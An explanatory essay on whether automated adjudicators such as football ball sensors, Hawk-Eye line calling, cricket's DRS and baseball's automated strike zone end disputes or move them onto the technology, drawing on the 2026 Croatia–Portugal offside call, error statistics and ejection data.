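# Do automated adjudicators settle disagreements or move them to the tool?

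## What are automated adjudicators, and what would it mean to settle a dispute?

An automated adjudicator is a machine that gives a verdict on a particular case under a rule, or supplies the evidence the verdict depends on. Examples include cameras that call a tennis ball in or out, software that takes down posts for breaking a platform's rules, and language models that score another model's answers. People often introduce these machines to end arguments. Sometimes the arguments end, and sometimes people argue about the camera or the software instead. Commentators disagree about which outcome is typical.

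### One goal and five arguments

A football match on 2 July 2026 shows how much there can be to argue about. Croatia were losing 2–1 to Portugal in the World Cup's round of 32 when Joško Gvardiol put the ball in the net in the 103rd minute. Whether the goal stood depended on the offside rule, which penalises an attacker who is too far forward when a teammate plays the ball. Ivan Perišić's cross passed Igor Matanović, who may have brushed it with his head, and reached Mario Pašalić, who set up Gvardiol. If Matanović touched the ball, Pašalić was offside at that moment. Robson (2026) reports in *What to know about new rules and technology behind the World Cup's most contentious calls* that no touch was visible to the naked eye or in the replays. But sensors inside the ball, which take 500 readings a second, registered a touch, and the referee disallowed the goal.

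Some of the quarrel that followed was about what happened, namely whether Matanović touched the ball and whether anybody else did. *Pametna lopta "izbacila" Hrvatsku sa Svjetskog prvenstva* (2026), an article on the Croatian technology site Bug.hr, pointed out that a Portuguese defender had also played the ball, apparently on purpose, a few thousandths of a second later. That raised the question of whether the defender, rather than Matanović, had passed to Pašalić.

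Others accepted the touch and disputed the threshold, meaning the value at which a measurement or score changes the verdict. The rules of FIFA, football's world governing body, count hair as part of the body only "if it affects the movement or trajectory of the ball", according to Ghanaian Times' *Croatians complain about 'Snicko' tech World Cup balls* (2026). A Croatian website insisted that the ball had not changed course by a millimetre. The day after the match, the Croatian federation wrote to FIFA to complain that nobody had made clear whether a single hair's contact was enough or whether the officials thought the contact had bent the ball's path, according to Federalna's *HNS traži objašnjenje od FIFA-e zbog spornih sudijskih odluka* (2026). Someone who trusts the sensor completely can still make this objection.

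There was also a dispute about the instrument. FIFA published a graph of the sensor data overnight, and Bug.hr complained that it left out Perišić's cross and the defender's touch. If the graph had shown every contact, viewers could have checked for themselves that it matched the pictures.

A separate complaint was about whether this goal should have been reviewed at all. Football introduced the video assistant referee, or VAR, an official who watches replays, to correct "clear and obvious" mistakes, and missing a touch that no replay can show hardly seems to be one. The federation made a similar objection to a penalty that Portugal won after a video review, because the referee had been standing close by and had seen no foul. Spectators often cannot tell which decisions qualify for review. *Video Assistant Referee VAR judgement versus measurement* (2020) calls the dividing line in English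 football "somewhat mysterious to the regular football fan".

Finally, people disagreed about who should decide. In its letter, the federation called it fundamentally wrong for a barely perceptible vibration to settle such an important match. Bruno Marić, a Croatian referee, was less critical in the Ghanaian Times report. He favours the technology but thinks officials should also have to find visual evidence of any touch the chip registers.

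These are five different disputes (about fact, threshold, instrument, coverage and authority), and winning one does not win the others. A dispute is settled when the parties stop pursuing it, whether or not the verdict was correct. It is displaced when the argument shifts from the original call to the tool, its settings, its inputs or the calls it does not cover.

### Measuring, predicting and classifying

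What people can argue about also depends on what the machine does. A machine that locates a ball is measuring the ball's actual position, so a better instrument could in principle check its answer. Every instrument has some measurement error, the difference between its reading and the true value. For most readings this error does not matter because the ball was nowhere near the threshold, but close to the threshold it can change the verdict. Some sports therefore use a tolerance band, a range around the threshold in which a default, such as the umpire's original call, applies instead of the machine's reading.

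The ball's sensor takes 500 readings a second, or one every two milliseconds, and a ball moving at 20 metres a second travels four centimetres in that time. If Matanović and the defender touched the ball only a few thousandths of a second apart, only a reading or two separated the contacts. Measuring machines can also fail in simpler ways. Smithsonian Magazine's *When Algorithms Take the Field* (2025) recounts that the company Hawk-Eye apologised to football fans in 2020 and again in 2022 for wrong calls by its goal-line system, after players crowding the goal had blocked the cameras.

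A machine might instead award a student the grade it predicts she would have earned in an exam that never took place. There is no exam script to check this prediction against. Testing the method on earlier years may show that it does well on average, but not what this student would have got. The boundary between prediction and measurement is not sharp, since some ball-tracking systems also calculate part of a path that no camera recorded.

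A machine that labels posts as hate speech classifies them into a category whose boundaries people have defined in words. The only way to check its labels is to compare them with other people's judgments of the same posts, and those people will not always agree.

The three tasks differ in their reference standard, which is whatever is treated as the right answer when someone measures the machine's accuracy. The standard may be high-speed camera footage for a ball, past results for a grade, or the label that trained reviewers chose for a post. An "accuracy of 95%" means 95% agreement with that standard, and a critic can always dispute the standard. The Croatian case was awkward for this reason, because the sensor was more sensitive than the replays and the public had no independent record to check its reading against.

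A false positive occurs when the machine reports something that isn't there, such as a touch that never happened or hate speech in a harmless joke. A false negative occurs when it misses a real instance. Moving the threshold usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other. If the ball's software treats smaller vibrations as touches, it will miss fewer real touches but report more false ones. Calibration, which means checking or adjusting an instrument so that its readings match what they are meant to represent, can reduce both kinds of error, but someone still has to decide which is worse.

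It also matters whether the machine decides or advises. At Wimbledon in 2025 the electronic system made the line calls itself, and it missed three calls in one game when an operator switched it off by mistake, according to the BBC's *'Human error'*. In the Croatian match the referee, Espen Eskås, made the decision. LAOLA1's *Kroatien bestohlen?* (2026) reports that he went to the pitchside monitor, found that the television pictures did not resolve the question, and ruled offside, with the chip as the deciding factor. A referee with no other evidence is hardly free to reject what is formally only advice, so a machine that supplies the decisive evidence counts as an adjudicator even when a person announces the result.

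### Three views of what the machine does to the argument

On 3 July two newspapers covered Croatia's disallowed goal against Portugal. Ruiz (2026), in *La FIFA acaba con la polémica del Portugal - Croacia*, wrote that FIFA had ended the controversy because the sensor confirmed the offside. La Nación's *El gol anulado a Croacia en el final del partido con Portugal* (2026) called the same decision the biggest scandal of the World Cup.

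People often argue over close calls because nobody had a good view and the two sides want different answers. Supporters of the view that machines settle disputes argue that a device neither side controls, working under a rule both accepted before they knew whom it would favour, supplies the missing view and makes wishful thinking harder to keep up. In a 2010 paper summarised on Cardiff University's *Hawk Eye Debate*, a page that collects work on sports technology, the sociologist Harry Collins argues that television has given anyone with a set good grounds to question umpires. If he is right, the arguments were growing anyway, and an unaided official knows less than the audience at home. Supporters can add that a call everybody accepts makes no headlines, so press coverage will always reflect badly on the machine.

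Those who think that machines move disputes to the tool reply that every automated verdict rests on human choices about thresholds, calibration and coverage. These choices used to be hidden in an official's judgement, but once they are written down or built into a device, the losing side has something specific to challenge. Cyprus Mail's *Mission creep* (2026) places technology at the centre of every major controversy at the 2026 World Cup, and Upreti, Iannacci and Karanasios (2026), in *VAR was supposed to reduce human refereeing errors*, doubt that more technology and intervention will resolve some of the core issues. Collins and Evans (2008) had already warned in *You cannot be serious!* that graphics which hide measurement error could lead viewers to overestimate how well devices can resolve human disagreement.

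The World Cup evidence for displacement is weaker than it sounds, because a list of the biggest controversies doesn't show how many there would have been without the machines. Three of the other calls that Robson describes were about whether a player had dived or committed a foul, which officials judged by watching replays, without any sensor measurement. The two camps are partly counting different things, since one counts the calls that no longer cause disputes and the other counts the disputes that remain.

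A third possibility is that the machine ends the dispute by changing what the dispute is about. Philosophers of sport had already raised a version of this idea about human umpires. In 2010 the baseball umpire Jim Joyce called a runner safe at first base, which cost the pitcher Armando Galarraga a perfect game, one in which no batter reaches base. Nearly everyone said that Joyce was wrong. Griffioen (2015), in *Why Jim Joyce Wasn't Wrong*, objects that this assumes a runner is safe or out independently of the umpire's ruling. If a runner is instead out because the umpire says so, the umpire cannot be mistaken, and neither can a machine that takes over the job. If "strike" just means what the system reports as a strike, there is no separate fact to dispute, though people may well dispute whether "strike" should mean that.

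Few games or legal systems go that far. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* discusses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's contrast between law and a game of "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer chooses. Hart thought courts have some discretion, but not that much. A ruling can be final and still be wrong under the rule it was supposed to apply. NHPR's *Nobody's Perfect* takes a middle position on baseball. It holds that there are facts about who was out, but that they become clear only within the game, and that disputing calls is part of playing. It treats the implications for computerised strike calls as a hard question.

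People can also redefine a term without announcing it. Under FIFA's rule, contact with hair counts as a touch only if it affected the ball's movement, but the sensor registers contact. If officials treat any registered contact as enough, they have changed what counts as a touch. Contact strong enough to register may always move the ball a little, but if that counted as affecting its movement, the exception for hair would almost never apply.

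### Correct verdicts and accepted ones

A verdict is correct if it gets the facts right and applies the rule properly. It is accepted if the people who lose by it stop disputing it. An umpire's mistake that nobody notices is incorrect but accepted. The Croatian call may be correct but not accepted. FIFA maintains that it was correct, but Croatia's federation kept disputing it. Marić's point about visual evidence concerns acceptance. He said that where nobody can see the evidence "doubt will always remain", but did not claim that the sensor had misread the touch. In the 2010 paper, Collins similarly distinguishes justice from accuracy and argues that restrained use of technology serves justice best.

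Greater accuracy can even make people less willing to accept a decision. Without the chip, Gvardiol's goal would probably have stood, and Portugal would have had little to complain about because it would have had no picture of a touch to point to. The sensor may have corrected an error, but hardly anyone would have known about that error without it.

Acceptance also does not show that a verdict was good. People drop a dispute because they found the machine's verdict convincing, but also because an appeal costs too much, they do not know they can appeal, or the match is already over. The dispute counts as settled in each case, so anyone who wants to credit the machine has to find out why people dropped it.

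### Counting disputes

Researchers cannot observe disagreement directly, so they count its traces. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, a study in the sociology of law, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat describe three steps that lead to a dispute. Someone notices an injury (naming), holds somebody responsible for it (blaming) and asks for a remedy (claiming). People can drop out at each step.

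Appeals record only the disagreements that people formally raise. A user whose post disappears knows about it and can appeal, but a user driven off the platform by a hateful post may never learn that a classifier checked the post and allowed it. Appeals against removals therefore reveal false positives much better than false negatives. The number of appeals also depends on how easy and how limited they are. A player with two challenges left will save them for a big point, while a user with an "appeal" button and no limit has little reason to hold back. Appeals may therefore rise only because a platform added a button, even if disagreement hasn't increased.

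The overturn rate is the share of challenged decisions that reviewers reverse, and people easily mistake it for the machine's error rate. If a system makes 1,000 calls and gets 50 wrong, its error rate is 5%. If people challenge 60 of the 1,000 calls, including 30 of the wrong ones, and reviewers judge every challenge correctly, the overturn rate is 50%.

| | Wrong calls | Right calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
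| Challenged | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Not challenged | 20 | 920 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The overturn rate is 30 out of 60, or 50%, while the error rate is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. A headline claiming that the machine "gets it wrong half the time" would overstate the error rate tenfold. Appeal statistics also leave out the 20 wrong calls in the table that nobody challenged.

The overturn rate can stay the same even when the machine improves a lot. Suppose engineers cut the errors from 50 to 10, and players now challenge 20 calls, including all 10 wrong ones. The overturn rate is still 50%. The rate can also change when the machine hasn't. If players in the original example become more selective and challenge only 20 calls, 18 of them wrong, the rate rises to 90%. Reviewers also make mistakes, so in practice the rate measures how often they disagree with the machine.

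Ejections, in which a baseball umpire sends off a player or manager for arguing, are public and easy to count. They miss any protest the umpire tolerates, and some umpires tolerate more than others. Lawsuits capture grievances serious enough to be worth hiring a lawyer, and they can raise questions about who had the right to use the machine, which an appeal form may not allow. But they are slow and expensive, and most aggrieved people never file one.

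Surveys can reach people who gave up or never complained. But someone may approve of a technology in general and still be furious about a particular decision, so the wording of the question matters a lot. Surveys also cannot find harms that the victims never noticed. Fitzgerald and Dickins, in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, make this point about research on grievances generally: many injuries that people do not perceive "have no hope of being recorded", however good the study.

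To detect displacement, a researcher also has to look at what each complaint is about. Suppose a league installs cameras, and arguments over line calls fall from 100 a season to 10 while complaints about the cameras rise from none to 60. A researcher who counts only line-call arguments will find a drop of 90%, but the total has fallen by only 30%, and most of the remaining arguments are about the cameras.

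## Can a line-calling machine end arguments about where the ball landed?

Tennis ought to suit an automated adjudicator. The rule leaves little to interpret, because a ball that touches any part of the line is in, and cameras can measure where the ball landed. The best-known system is Hawk-Eye. The International Tennis Federation (ITF), the sport's world governing body, approved it in October 2005 for reviewing officials' calls, and it was first used officially three months later at the Hopman Cup, according to the ITF's *Line Calling* (2021).

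For years tennis used Hawk-Eye mostly for appeals. Line judges made the calls, and players could challenge a few of them in each set. Since 2025 the men's tour has used machines instead of line judges for every line call.

### From camera images to a verdict

According to Hawk-Eye's *Electronic Line Calling Technology* (2016), a short guide from the manufacturer, the system works roughly like this:

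1. Up to ten cameras around the court film the ball.
2. Software finds the ball in each image and marks its centre.
3. Because technicians have calibrated the cameras, the software can combine several views and work out the ball's position in three dimensions.
4. It repeats this for every frame and joins the positions into a single path.
5. From the path it calculates which patch of the court the ball touched, and so whether that patch overlapped the line.
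6. It draws an animation of the result for the players and the crowd.

Small errors enter at every stage. Wind shakes the cameras, and shadows make the ball harder to pick out. Collins and Evans discuss a 2003 engineering paper on the system, which reported that the ball may cover as few as two pixels in a long shot and that a fast ball can smear into a streak. The ball also moves between images. At 120 frames a second, the rate the website Cricinfo gave for cricket in 2004, a ball moving at 150 mph travels 56 cm between images. The bounce lasts less than a hundredth of a second, so the cameras may miss much of it, and the software then has to infer the rest from the ball's flight.

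Even if a machine knew the ball's path perfectly, there would be some doubt about where the ball landed. The ITF's *Electronic Line-Calling Systems* (2026), which sets out procedures for testing these machines, explains that the ball flattens as it lands, and that a faster ball usually flattens more and touches a larger patch of ground. The ball also slides or rolls, so it leaves the court at a different spot from where it first touched. The real line is less exact than the software's version of it. Collins and Evans point out that paint on grass has no edge sharp to the millimetre, and that tennis balls are furry.

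People have to run the system too. At the Oval cricket ground in London, Phil Madeley found its operators at a bank of screens in a van behind a stand. In tennis, an operator has to select the correct service box and start the tracking before every serve, according to a guide from the LTA, the governing body of British tennis. A mistake at this stage can matter far more than a measurement error of a few millimetres.

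### One millimetre at Wimbledon

In the 2007 Wimbledon men's final, an official called one of Rafael Nadal's shots out. Nadal challenged, and Hawk-Eye showed the ball landing 1 mm in. His opponent, Roger Federer, was so annoyed that he asked the umpire whether the machine could be turned off.

Collins and Evans noticed that the company's website gave the system's mean error as 3.6 mm, more than three times the margin of the call. The company had not published how the errors were spread, so Collins and Evans worked out what would follow if they had a normal distribution, or bell curve. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, would be about 1.25 times the mean error, or 4.5 mm, and about one reading in 20 would be wrong by more than 9 mm.

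Under the same assumptions, the chance that Nadal's ball was out is roughly 41%. It was out if the reading erred by more than 1 mm in his favour. One millimetre is 0.22 standard deviations, and 41% of a bell curve lies beyond that point on one side. For a ball read as 10 mm in, the chance is about 1%. These estimates treat all landing spots near the line as equally likely beforehand and ignore other evidence, such as the line judge's call.

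Lower error figures have appeared since. Hawk-Eye's 2016 guide gives a mean error of 2.6 mm, measured against a high-speed camera in the ITF's 2006 tests, and The Mary Sue's *Hawk-Eye, The Line-Calling Sports Camera, Might Not Be As Accurate* mentions an average of 2.2 mm. It isn't clear how much of the drop from 3.6 mm reflects a better system, since the tests that produced the 2.6 mm figure were already over when the website was quoting 3.6 mm. The table shows how much a better system would help, giving the chance that a ball the machine reads as in was really out, on the same bell-curve assumption.

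| Mean error | Read as 1 mm in | Read as 5 mm in | Read as 10 mm in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 mm | 41% | 13% | 1.3% |
| 2.6 mm | 38% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 2.2 mm | 36% | 3% | 0.01% |

Better cameras help a lot when the ball lands 10 mm from the line, but hardly at all when it lands 1 mm away. Some balls will land too close to the line for even the best instrument to resolve.

Such balls are a minority even among the calls that players dispute. The psychologist George Mather told Collins and Evans that, of 1,380 challenges he had analysed, roughly 13% were on balls within 5 mm of the line and 25% on balls within 10 mm, by Hawk-Eye's readings. In the other three-quarters, the measurement error would almost never change the verdict. Players who challenge those calls get an answer that nobody has much reason to doubt, which the line judges could not offer.

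The ITF's approval test allowed some wrong calls close to the line. When Collins and Evans asked about it in 2008, the federation said that the system had to get every call right unless the ball landed within 5 mm of the line's outer edge. Within that margin, a wrong call was acceptable if the system's reading was off by no more than 10 mm. A system could therefore pass the test after reading a ball 4 mm out as 2 mm in, but not after reading it as 8 mm in. A full evaluation usually involved 100 to 120 bounces, about a tenth of them within 5 mm of the line.

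Collins and Evans accepted that Hawk-Eye was probably better than a human judge in most circumstances, but they objected to the animation, which showed a crisp ball mark beside a crisp line. They had met university professors with technical backgrounds who did not realise they were watching a reconstruction. At the 2008 Australian Open, viewers who saw Hawk-Eye decide a call got no ordinary replay to compare it with. Collins and Evans wanted the graphic to include an error bar or a confidence level, and a Cardiff University statement, *We can be serious* (2008), called for a "health" warning.

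According to Popular Science's *How Accurate Is Hawk-Eye, Tennis's Ball-Caller?*, Hawk-Eye's makers replied that the errors do not follow a normal distribution, and the system's inventor, Paul Hawkins, said that it had made the right call every time in tests. The first reply may well be correct, and it would make very large errors rarer than the bell curve implies, but it would do much less to make a 1 mm call reliable. If no error exceeded 10 mm and errors fell equally in both directions, a mean error of 3.6 mm would still require at least 29% of readings to be wrong by more than 1 mm. A ball read as 1 mm in would then be out at least 14% of the time.

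A perfect test record is also less impressive if the tests included only about ten very close balls, as the ITF's did. A machine that misjudged one in ten such balls on average would still have about a 35% chance of getting all ten right.

The sport's other reply was that educating viewers about error was not its job. Stuart Miller, who ran the ITF's technical centre, said in 2008: "I'm not sure that the role of Hawk-Eye is public education". That is partly reasonable, since a tournament needs a winner and an error bar cannot decide one. But it leaves a player like Federer with a picture that looks certain and contradicts what he saw.

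The company conceded that it could not prove conclusively that the ball in the 2007 call was in. It argued that people misjudge such balls because a fast ball can clip the line, skid, and bounce up well behind it. If so, officials had been wrongly calling these balls out throughout the history of tennis. Collins and Evans thought the machine should go on calling them out. Their "Automated Decision Principle" is to remove random human mistakes but keep the consistent ones, because players and spectators have built the game around those. The drawback is that a player whose shot touched the line would lose the point even though the rules say the ball was in. They also considered defining "in" as whatever Hawk-Eye shows. Players would then put a surprising call down to bad luck, as cricketers do when a ball brushes the stumps without dislodging the small wooden bails on top.

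In tennis, the line-calling machine's ruling is final, but that has not convinced players that the ball landed where the machine shows it. In Dubai in 2007, Mikhail Youzhny challenged an "out" call against him and won the challenge, although the mark on the court was outside the line. His opponent, Nadal, told the umpire that the ball was out, and the umpire replied that he knew. Youzhny also thought it was out and said he had challenged only because the point was important.

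### Cricket's umpire's call

Cricket uses the same cameras for a harder job. A batter can be out leg before wicket, or lbw, if the ball hits his leg when it would otherwise have hit the stumps, the three upright sticks behind him. Nobody can film what would have happened, so the software extends the ball's path beyond the leg.

In ESPNcricinfo's *Give Hawk-Eye a chance*, the Australian fast bowler Dennis Lillee objects that no gadget can tell whether a ball is about to hit a crack or a damp patch. Hawkins answered that the system does not have to, because it tracks the ball after the bounce. To do this, the cameras need to see enough of the ball's flight between the bounce and the batter's leg, which Hawkins put at one to two feet. He said the system was accurate to within 5 mm in most cases, and to within 20 mm when the ball struck the batter soon after bouncing.

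Cricket's Decision Review System (DRS) gives each side a limited number of reviews. If the projected path shows that the ball would only have clipped the stumps, the on-field umpire's original decision stands. This tolerance band is called "umpire's call".

| Projected path | Umpire said out | Umpire said not out |
|---|---|---|
| Misses the stumps | Not out | Not out |
| Less than half the ball hits | Out | Not out |
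| Half the ball or more hits | Out | Out |

The band replaces one disputed threshold with two. Suppose the umpire has turned down two appeals, and the projections show 49% of one ball hitting the stumps and 51% of the other. The paths differ by about a millimetre and a half, yet the first batter stays and the second is out. If the umpire had given both batters out, both would stay out, but a millimetre could still decide a review where the ball was close to missing the stumps altogether. Tennis would have the same problem with a 5 mm band that left the original call in place. Nadal's shot in 2007 would have stayed out, and players would now be arguing about balls that the machine put 4.9 mm or 5.1 mm in.

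The middle row of the table annoys players most, because the same ball can be out or not out depending on what the umpire first thought. During the 2024 series in India, Ben Stokes, then England's captain, wanted to abolish umpire's call. "If the ball is hitting the stumps, it is hitting the stumps," he told reporters, according to Wisden. He has a point about the size of the band, which at half a cricket ball, or about 36 mm, is several times the error that Hawkins quoted for a typical delivery. The band therefore covers many balls that almost certainly would have hit, and measurement error alone cannot justify it. The better defence is that cricket introduced reviews to correct obvious mistakes and wanted the umpire to keep deciding the rest. In the same Wisden article, Hawkins says he thinks a sport starting from scratch would not need umpire's call.

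The band also changes who gets the benefit of the doubt. Traditionally the batter does, and umpires deliberately turned down close lbw appeals. Under umpire's call, the benefit goes to whichever side the umpire first ruled for, so a bowler who wins a doubtful decision keeps it. Collins and Evans proposed that the computer use smaller virtual stumps, so that every marginal ball would be not out. Identical balls would then get the same verdict and the tradition would survive, but the machine would overrule umpires more often.

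In 2016 the International Cricket Council widened the target that half the ball must hit, from the centres of the two outer stumps to their outside edges, which helped bowlers. In 2017 it let teams keep their review when the result was umpire's call. In 2021 it raised the top of the target but kept the umpire's call band.

In a 2012 paper listed by Cardiff University, Collins and Evans argue that cricket uses Hawk-Eye well and tennis uses it badly, largely because of how each conveys uncertainty. Cricket certainly tells viewers more, but the 2024 series still had disputes. When the umpire gave England's Zak Crawley out, the review upheld the decision as umpire's call, but the graphic wrongly showed the ball missing the stumps. In the next match, the tracking placed the bounce of a ball to Joe Root just in line with the stumps, which overturned the umpire's not-out decision. The former England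 captain Michael Vaughan was among the critics, and Wisden reports that Hawkins called his comments "factually incorrect". Nobody seems to have measured whether cricket has more or fewer such disputes than it would with a simple hit-or-miss rule.

Limits on reviews also cause problems. In *It might not be cricket, but it is cricket*, Adam Spencer (2013) describes a Test match in which England's Stuart Broad clearly hit the ball to the wicketkeeper and the umpire missed it. Australia had no reviews left. Broad, on 37 at the time, went on to score 65, and England won by 14 runs. Because the technology could have corrected the mistake at once, some of the blame moved from the umpire to the Australian captain, who had used his reviews badly.

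Operators have caused many of cricket's worst embarrassments. In the same 2013 match, an operator error left officials without the heat-sensitive camera that might have shown whether Jonathan Trott had hit the ball. Three years earlier, Hawkins had written an open letter attacking Virtual Eye's rival tracking system. Virtual Eye's *Response to Hawkins Open Letter* (2010) admitted that an operator's mistake had put "Decision Stands" on the screen instead of "Umpires Decision", but maintained that the result was unaffected.

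A more damaging case came in Adelaide in December 2025, during the Ashes, the Test series between Australia and England. England thought they had caught Australia's Alex Carey, who was on 72. The edge detector, which matches sound from a microphone in the stumps to the video, showed a noise before the ball reached the bat, and Carey survived the review. He went on to make a century and later said he thought he had hit that ball. BBG Sports, the company that ran the detector, accepted responsibility and concluded that its operator must have selected the wrong microphone. England got their review back, but the not-out decision stood.

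### What review did to the umpires

Line judges who know that a machine may check them can also start making different calls. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, looked for this effect in professional men's tennis. Hawk-Eye had recorded where balls landed at some tournaments before players could challenge calls, so the researchers could measure officials' accuracy the same way before and after challenges were introduced. They compared 109 matches without review and 589 with it, all from 2005 to 2009 and none on clay. They reconstructed the officials' original calls by matching the ball positions with records of challenges, and checked this method against video.

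Officials were more willing to call close balls "in" when their calls could be reviewed. Without review, they wrongly called "in" about 25% of the balls that landed up to 20 mm out. With review, that rate was 8.6 percentage points higher, after adjusting for the shot, the score and the type of match. The rate of wrong "out" calls on balls that landed up to 20 mm in fell by 4.1 percentage points.

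The likely reason is that the two mistakes have different consequences. If a judge fails to call a ball out and a player challenges successfully, the point is usually over. A wrong "out" stops the rally, so after the reversal the umpire has to decide whether to replay the point or award it, and the players can argue about that too. Officials also became less likely during a match to repeat the same kind of mistake after a successful challenge, and the change was larger after a wrong "out".

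The study is limited because tournaments did not adopt review at random. When the researchers compared only events that appeared in both periods, the shift was about a third smaller and no longer statistically significant. They also assumed Hawk-Eye's readings were correct, which is doubtful for the closest balls. That assumption probably inflates the error rates in both periods, but it is unlikely to explain the shift from one kind of error to the other.

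Collins and Evans predicted in 2008 that officials and players would become less confident about stopping a rally for a ball that looked out. The study's results fit that prediction for officials. Among balls within 10 cm of the line, wrong "out" calls were clearly more common than wrong "in" calls before review was introduced, and about equally common afterward.

Officials were at least as accurate overall when a machine could correct their mistakes. Among balls that landed within 10 cm of the line, they got about 14% wrong without review and 12.5% with it. Once the researchers adjust for the mix of shots and matches, that difference may be due to chance. But with review, officials miscalled a larger share of serves that landed very close to the line.

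Challenges corrected only about 3.5 of the 12.5 mistakes. The other nine stood because nobody challenged them, even though players rarely ran out of challenges. If the aim is only to settle disputes, these calls succeeded, because the players carried on. But they were wrong according to Hawk-Eye, which is a good argument for letting the machine make every call.

### After the line judges

The ATP, which runs the men's tour, said that live electronic calling would make its officiating more accurate and consistent. The change also ended challenges, in which the machine checked a person's line call. The LTA's guide says that because the live system announces every ball that it tracks as out, "there are no incorrect calls during the match", apart from possible operator errors. That is true only if the tracking is right, and there is no longer a human call to compare it with.

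Wimbledon replaced its line judges with electronic line calling in 2025. In one match that year, Sonay Kartal hit a backhand long, but no call came because an operator had accidentally switched the system off. Her opponent, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova, stopped playing. Under the rules, the umpire had to make the call himself, or replay the point if he could not tell. He ordered a replay, and Kartal won the point and then the game. Pavlyuchenkova complained to him that "they stole the game from me", according to the BBC, and said afterwards that he had told her he also saw the ball out. She and the umpire apparently agreed about where the ball had landed but disagreed about whether he should call it out when the machine had not.

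The club later announced that it had removed operators' ability to switch off the tracking by hand, according to AP's *Wimbledon blames human error for a mistake by the tech*. The system failed again in Taylor Fritz's match against Karen Khachanov, when the movement of a ball boy or girl interfered with it. City AM noted that players had hit 104,863 strokes on the show courts alone the year before. Two known failures in that many strokes would be an extraordinary record for human judges, but these were failures that everyone could see. A misreading of a few millimetres would go unnoticed because the tournament had no second measurement. Several players said they did not trust the calls.

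On clay, the ball leaves a mark that serves as a kind of second measurement. Umpires used to climb down and inspect it, and they still do at the French Open, which has kept its line judges. At other top clay tournaments, the machine's call now stands whatever the mark looks like. The Independent reported that an umpire at the 2025 Madrid Open warned Alexander Zverev for photographing a mark that Zverev thought proved the system wrong. At the same tournament a year later, the system gave Zheng Qinwen an ace although the mark appeared to be well out. Her opponent, Elena Rybakina, said of the system, "I won't trust it at all" (SuperSport, 2026).

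The ITF warns that clay marks can mislead because a bouncing ball pushes aside particles it never touched, leaving a mark larger than the real contact. This could explain a mark that touches the line when the machine has called the ball out. It does not explain Rybakina's complaint, since an oversized mark should make a ball look closer to the line. Either she was looking at the wrong mark or the system made an error much larger than a few millimetres. Rybakina blamed the system because she could find no mark near the spot shown in the television graphic.

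Bringing back the umpires would not end arguments about marks either. In June 2026 the Indian player Sumit Nagal complained about a lower-tier clay event in Poznan that still used human officials. He said they had missed a ball that was clearly out, and that the umpire then refused to come down and check the mark. IANS's *Sumit Nagal slams umpiring at ATP Challenger event* (2026) reports that he wanted tennis to make better use of technology.

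Wimbledon changed its system again in 2026, letting players request video reviews of some of the umpire's own decisions, such as whether a ball bounced twice or touched a player. They still cannot challenge a line call, according to Reuters' *Wimbledon to introduce video review technology* (2026). Sky Sports reports that players can request unlimited reviews, and that scoreboards now signal when a shot is out because spectators had struggled to hear the automated voice. The US Open added red lights for the same calls to the net posts on its two largest courts, according to Dickson's *US Open's new red-light system enhances service fault and out calls* (2026). The lights and scoreboards make calls harder to miss, but they don't give players a new way to contest a call they think is wrong.

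## Did baseball's automated strike zone reduce arguments?

Major League Baseball (MLB) offers something close to a before-and-after test. In 2025 its umpires had the final say on balls and strikes, and in 2026 players could ask a machine to check a call. Umpires ejected people for arguing in both seasons, so the number of ejections can be compared.

When a batter lets a pitch go by, the plate umpire calls it a strike if it passed through the strike zone and a ball if it didn't. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let him walk to first base. By MLB's own count, 99 of the 161 ejections in 2025 were related to these calls, according to the Associated Press' *Even with robot umpires, MLB managers will find reasons to argue* (2026). Not every manager expected the automated system to stop him from arguing. Kevin Cash of the Tampa Bay Rays pointed out that a team could need both its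 challenges in the first inning.

### Two challenges a team

The umpire still calls every pitch. A batter, pitcher or catcher who disagrees can tap his cap or helmet, and the Automated Ball-Strike System (ABS) checks the call with Hawk-Eye's cameras. Managers and coaches may not challenge. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. A team with none left at the start of an extra inning gets one more.

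The zone is a flat, upright rectangle above the middle of home plate, according to the *ABS Dashboard* (2026) on Baseball Savant, MLB's statistics site. It is 17 inches wide, like the plate, and runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. For a batter 6 feet tall, that is from 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground.

Players made 10,557 challenges in the regular season, a little over four a game, and the system overturned 5,686 calls, or 54%, according to the Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). That rate covers only challenged calls, so it is not the umpires' overall error rate. Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. Pitchers rarely challenged, making only 92 of the first 4,452 challenges, according to Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026).

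Because teams have a limit of two challenges, players must choose which calls to contest. Suppose that reversing a call would be worth G runs to a team, that losing a challenge would leave it C runs worse off later in the game, and that the player is right with probability p. He should challenge if pG > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(G + C). If G and C are equal, he should be more than 50% sure. With the bases loaded and two out, G might be four times C, so he should challenge if his chance of being right is above 20%. A low success rate may therefore reflect sensible risk-taking rather than poor judgment of pitches.

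Some teams were much better at challenging calls than others. By one estimate cited by the Associated Press, the Cincinnati Reds came out 16.8 runs ahead on challenges over the season and Cleveland came out 13.4 behind. The Los Angeles Dodgers were 8.5 runs behind and still won 100 games.

The limit on challenges keeps players from contesting every close pitch, but, as in cricket, some wrong calls stand because a team has run out of challenges or is saving them.

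### Ejections before and after

The most detailed comparison is *Ejections fell in baseball's first challenge season, except in the Giants dugout* (2026), from Grab Some Pine, a small Bay Area sports site. It gives totals from the box scores of all 2,430 games in 2025 and all 2,429 in 2026.

| Ejected by | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate umpire | 139 | 60 | −79 |
| Base umpires | 34 | 61 | +27 |
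| All umpires | 173 | 121 | −52 |

Plate umpires ejected fewer than half as many people as the year before. Base umpires ejected 27 more, which offset about a third of that drop, so total ejections fell by 30%. The site's writer, Grant Lombard, concluded that arguments had moved to the calls nobody can challenge.

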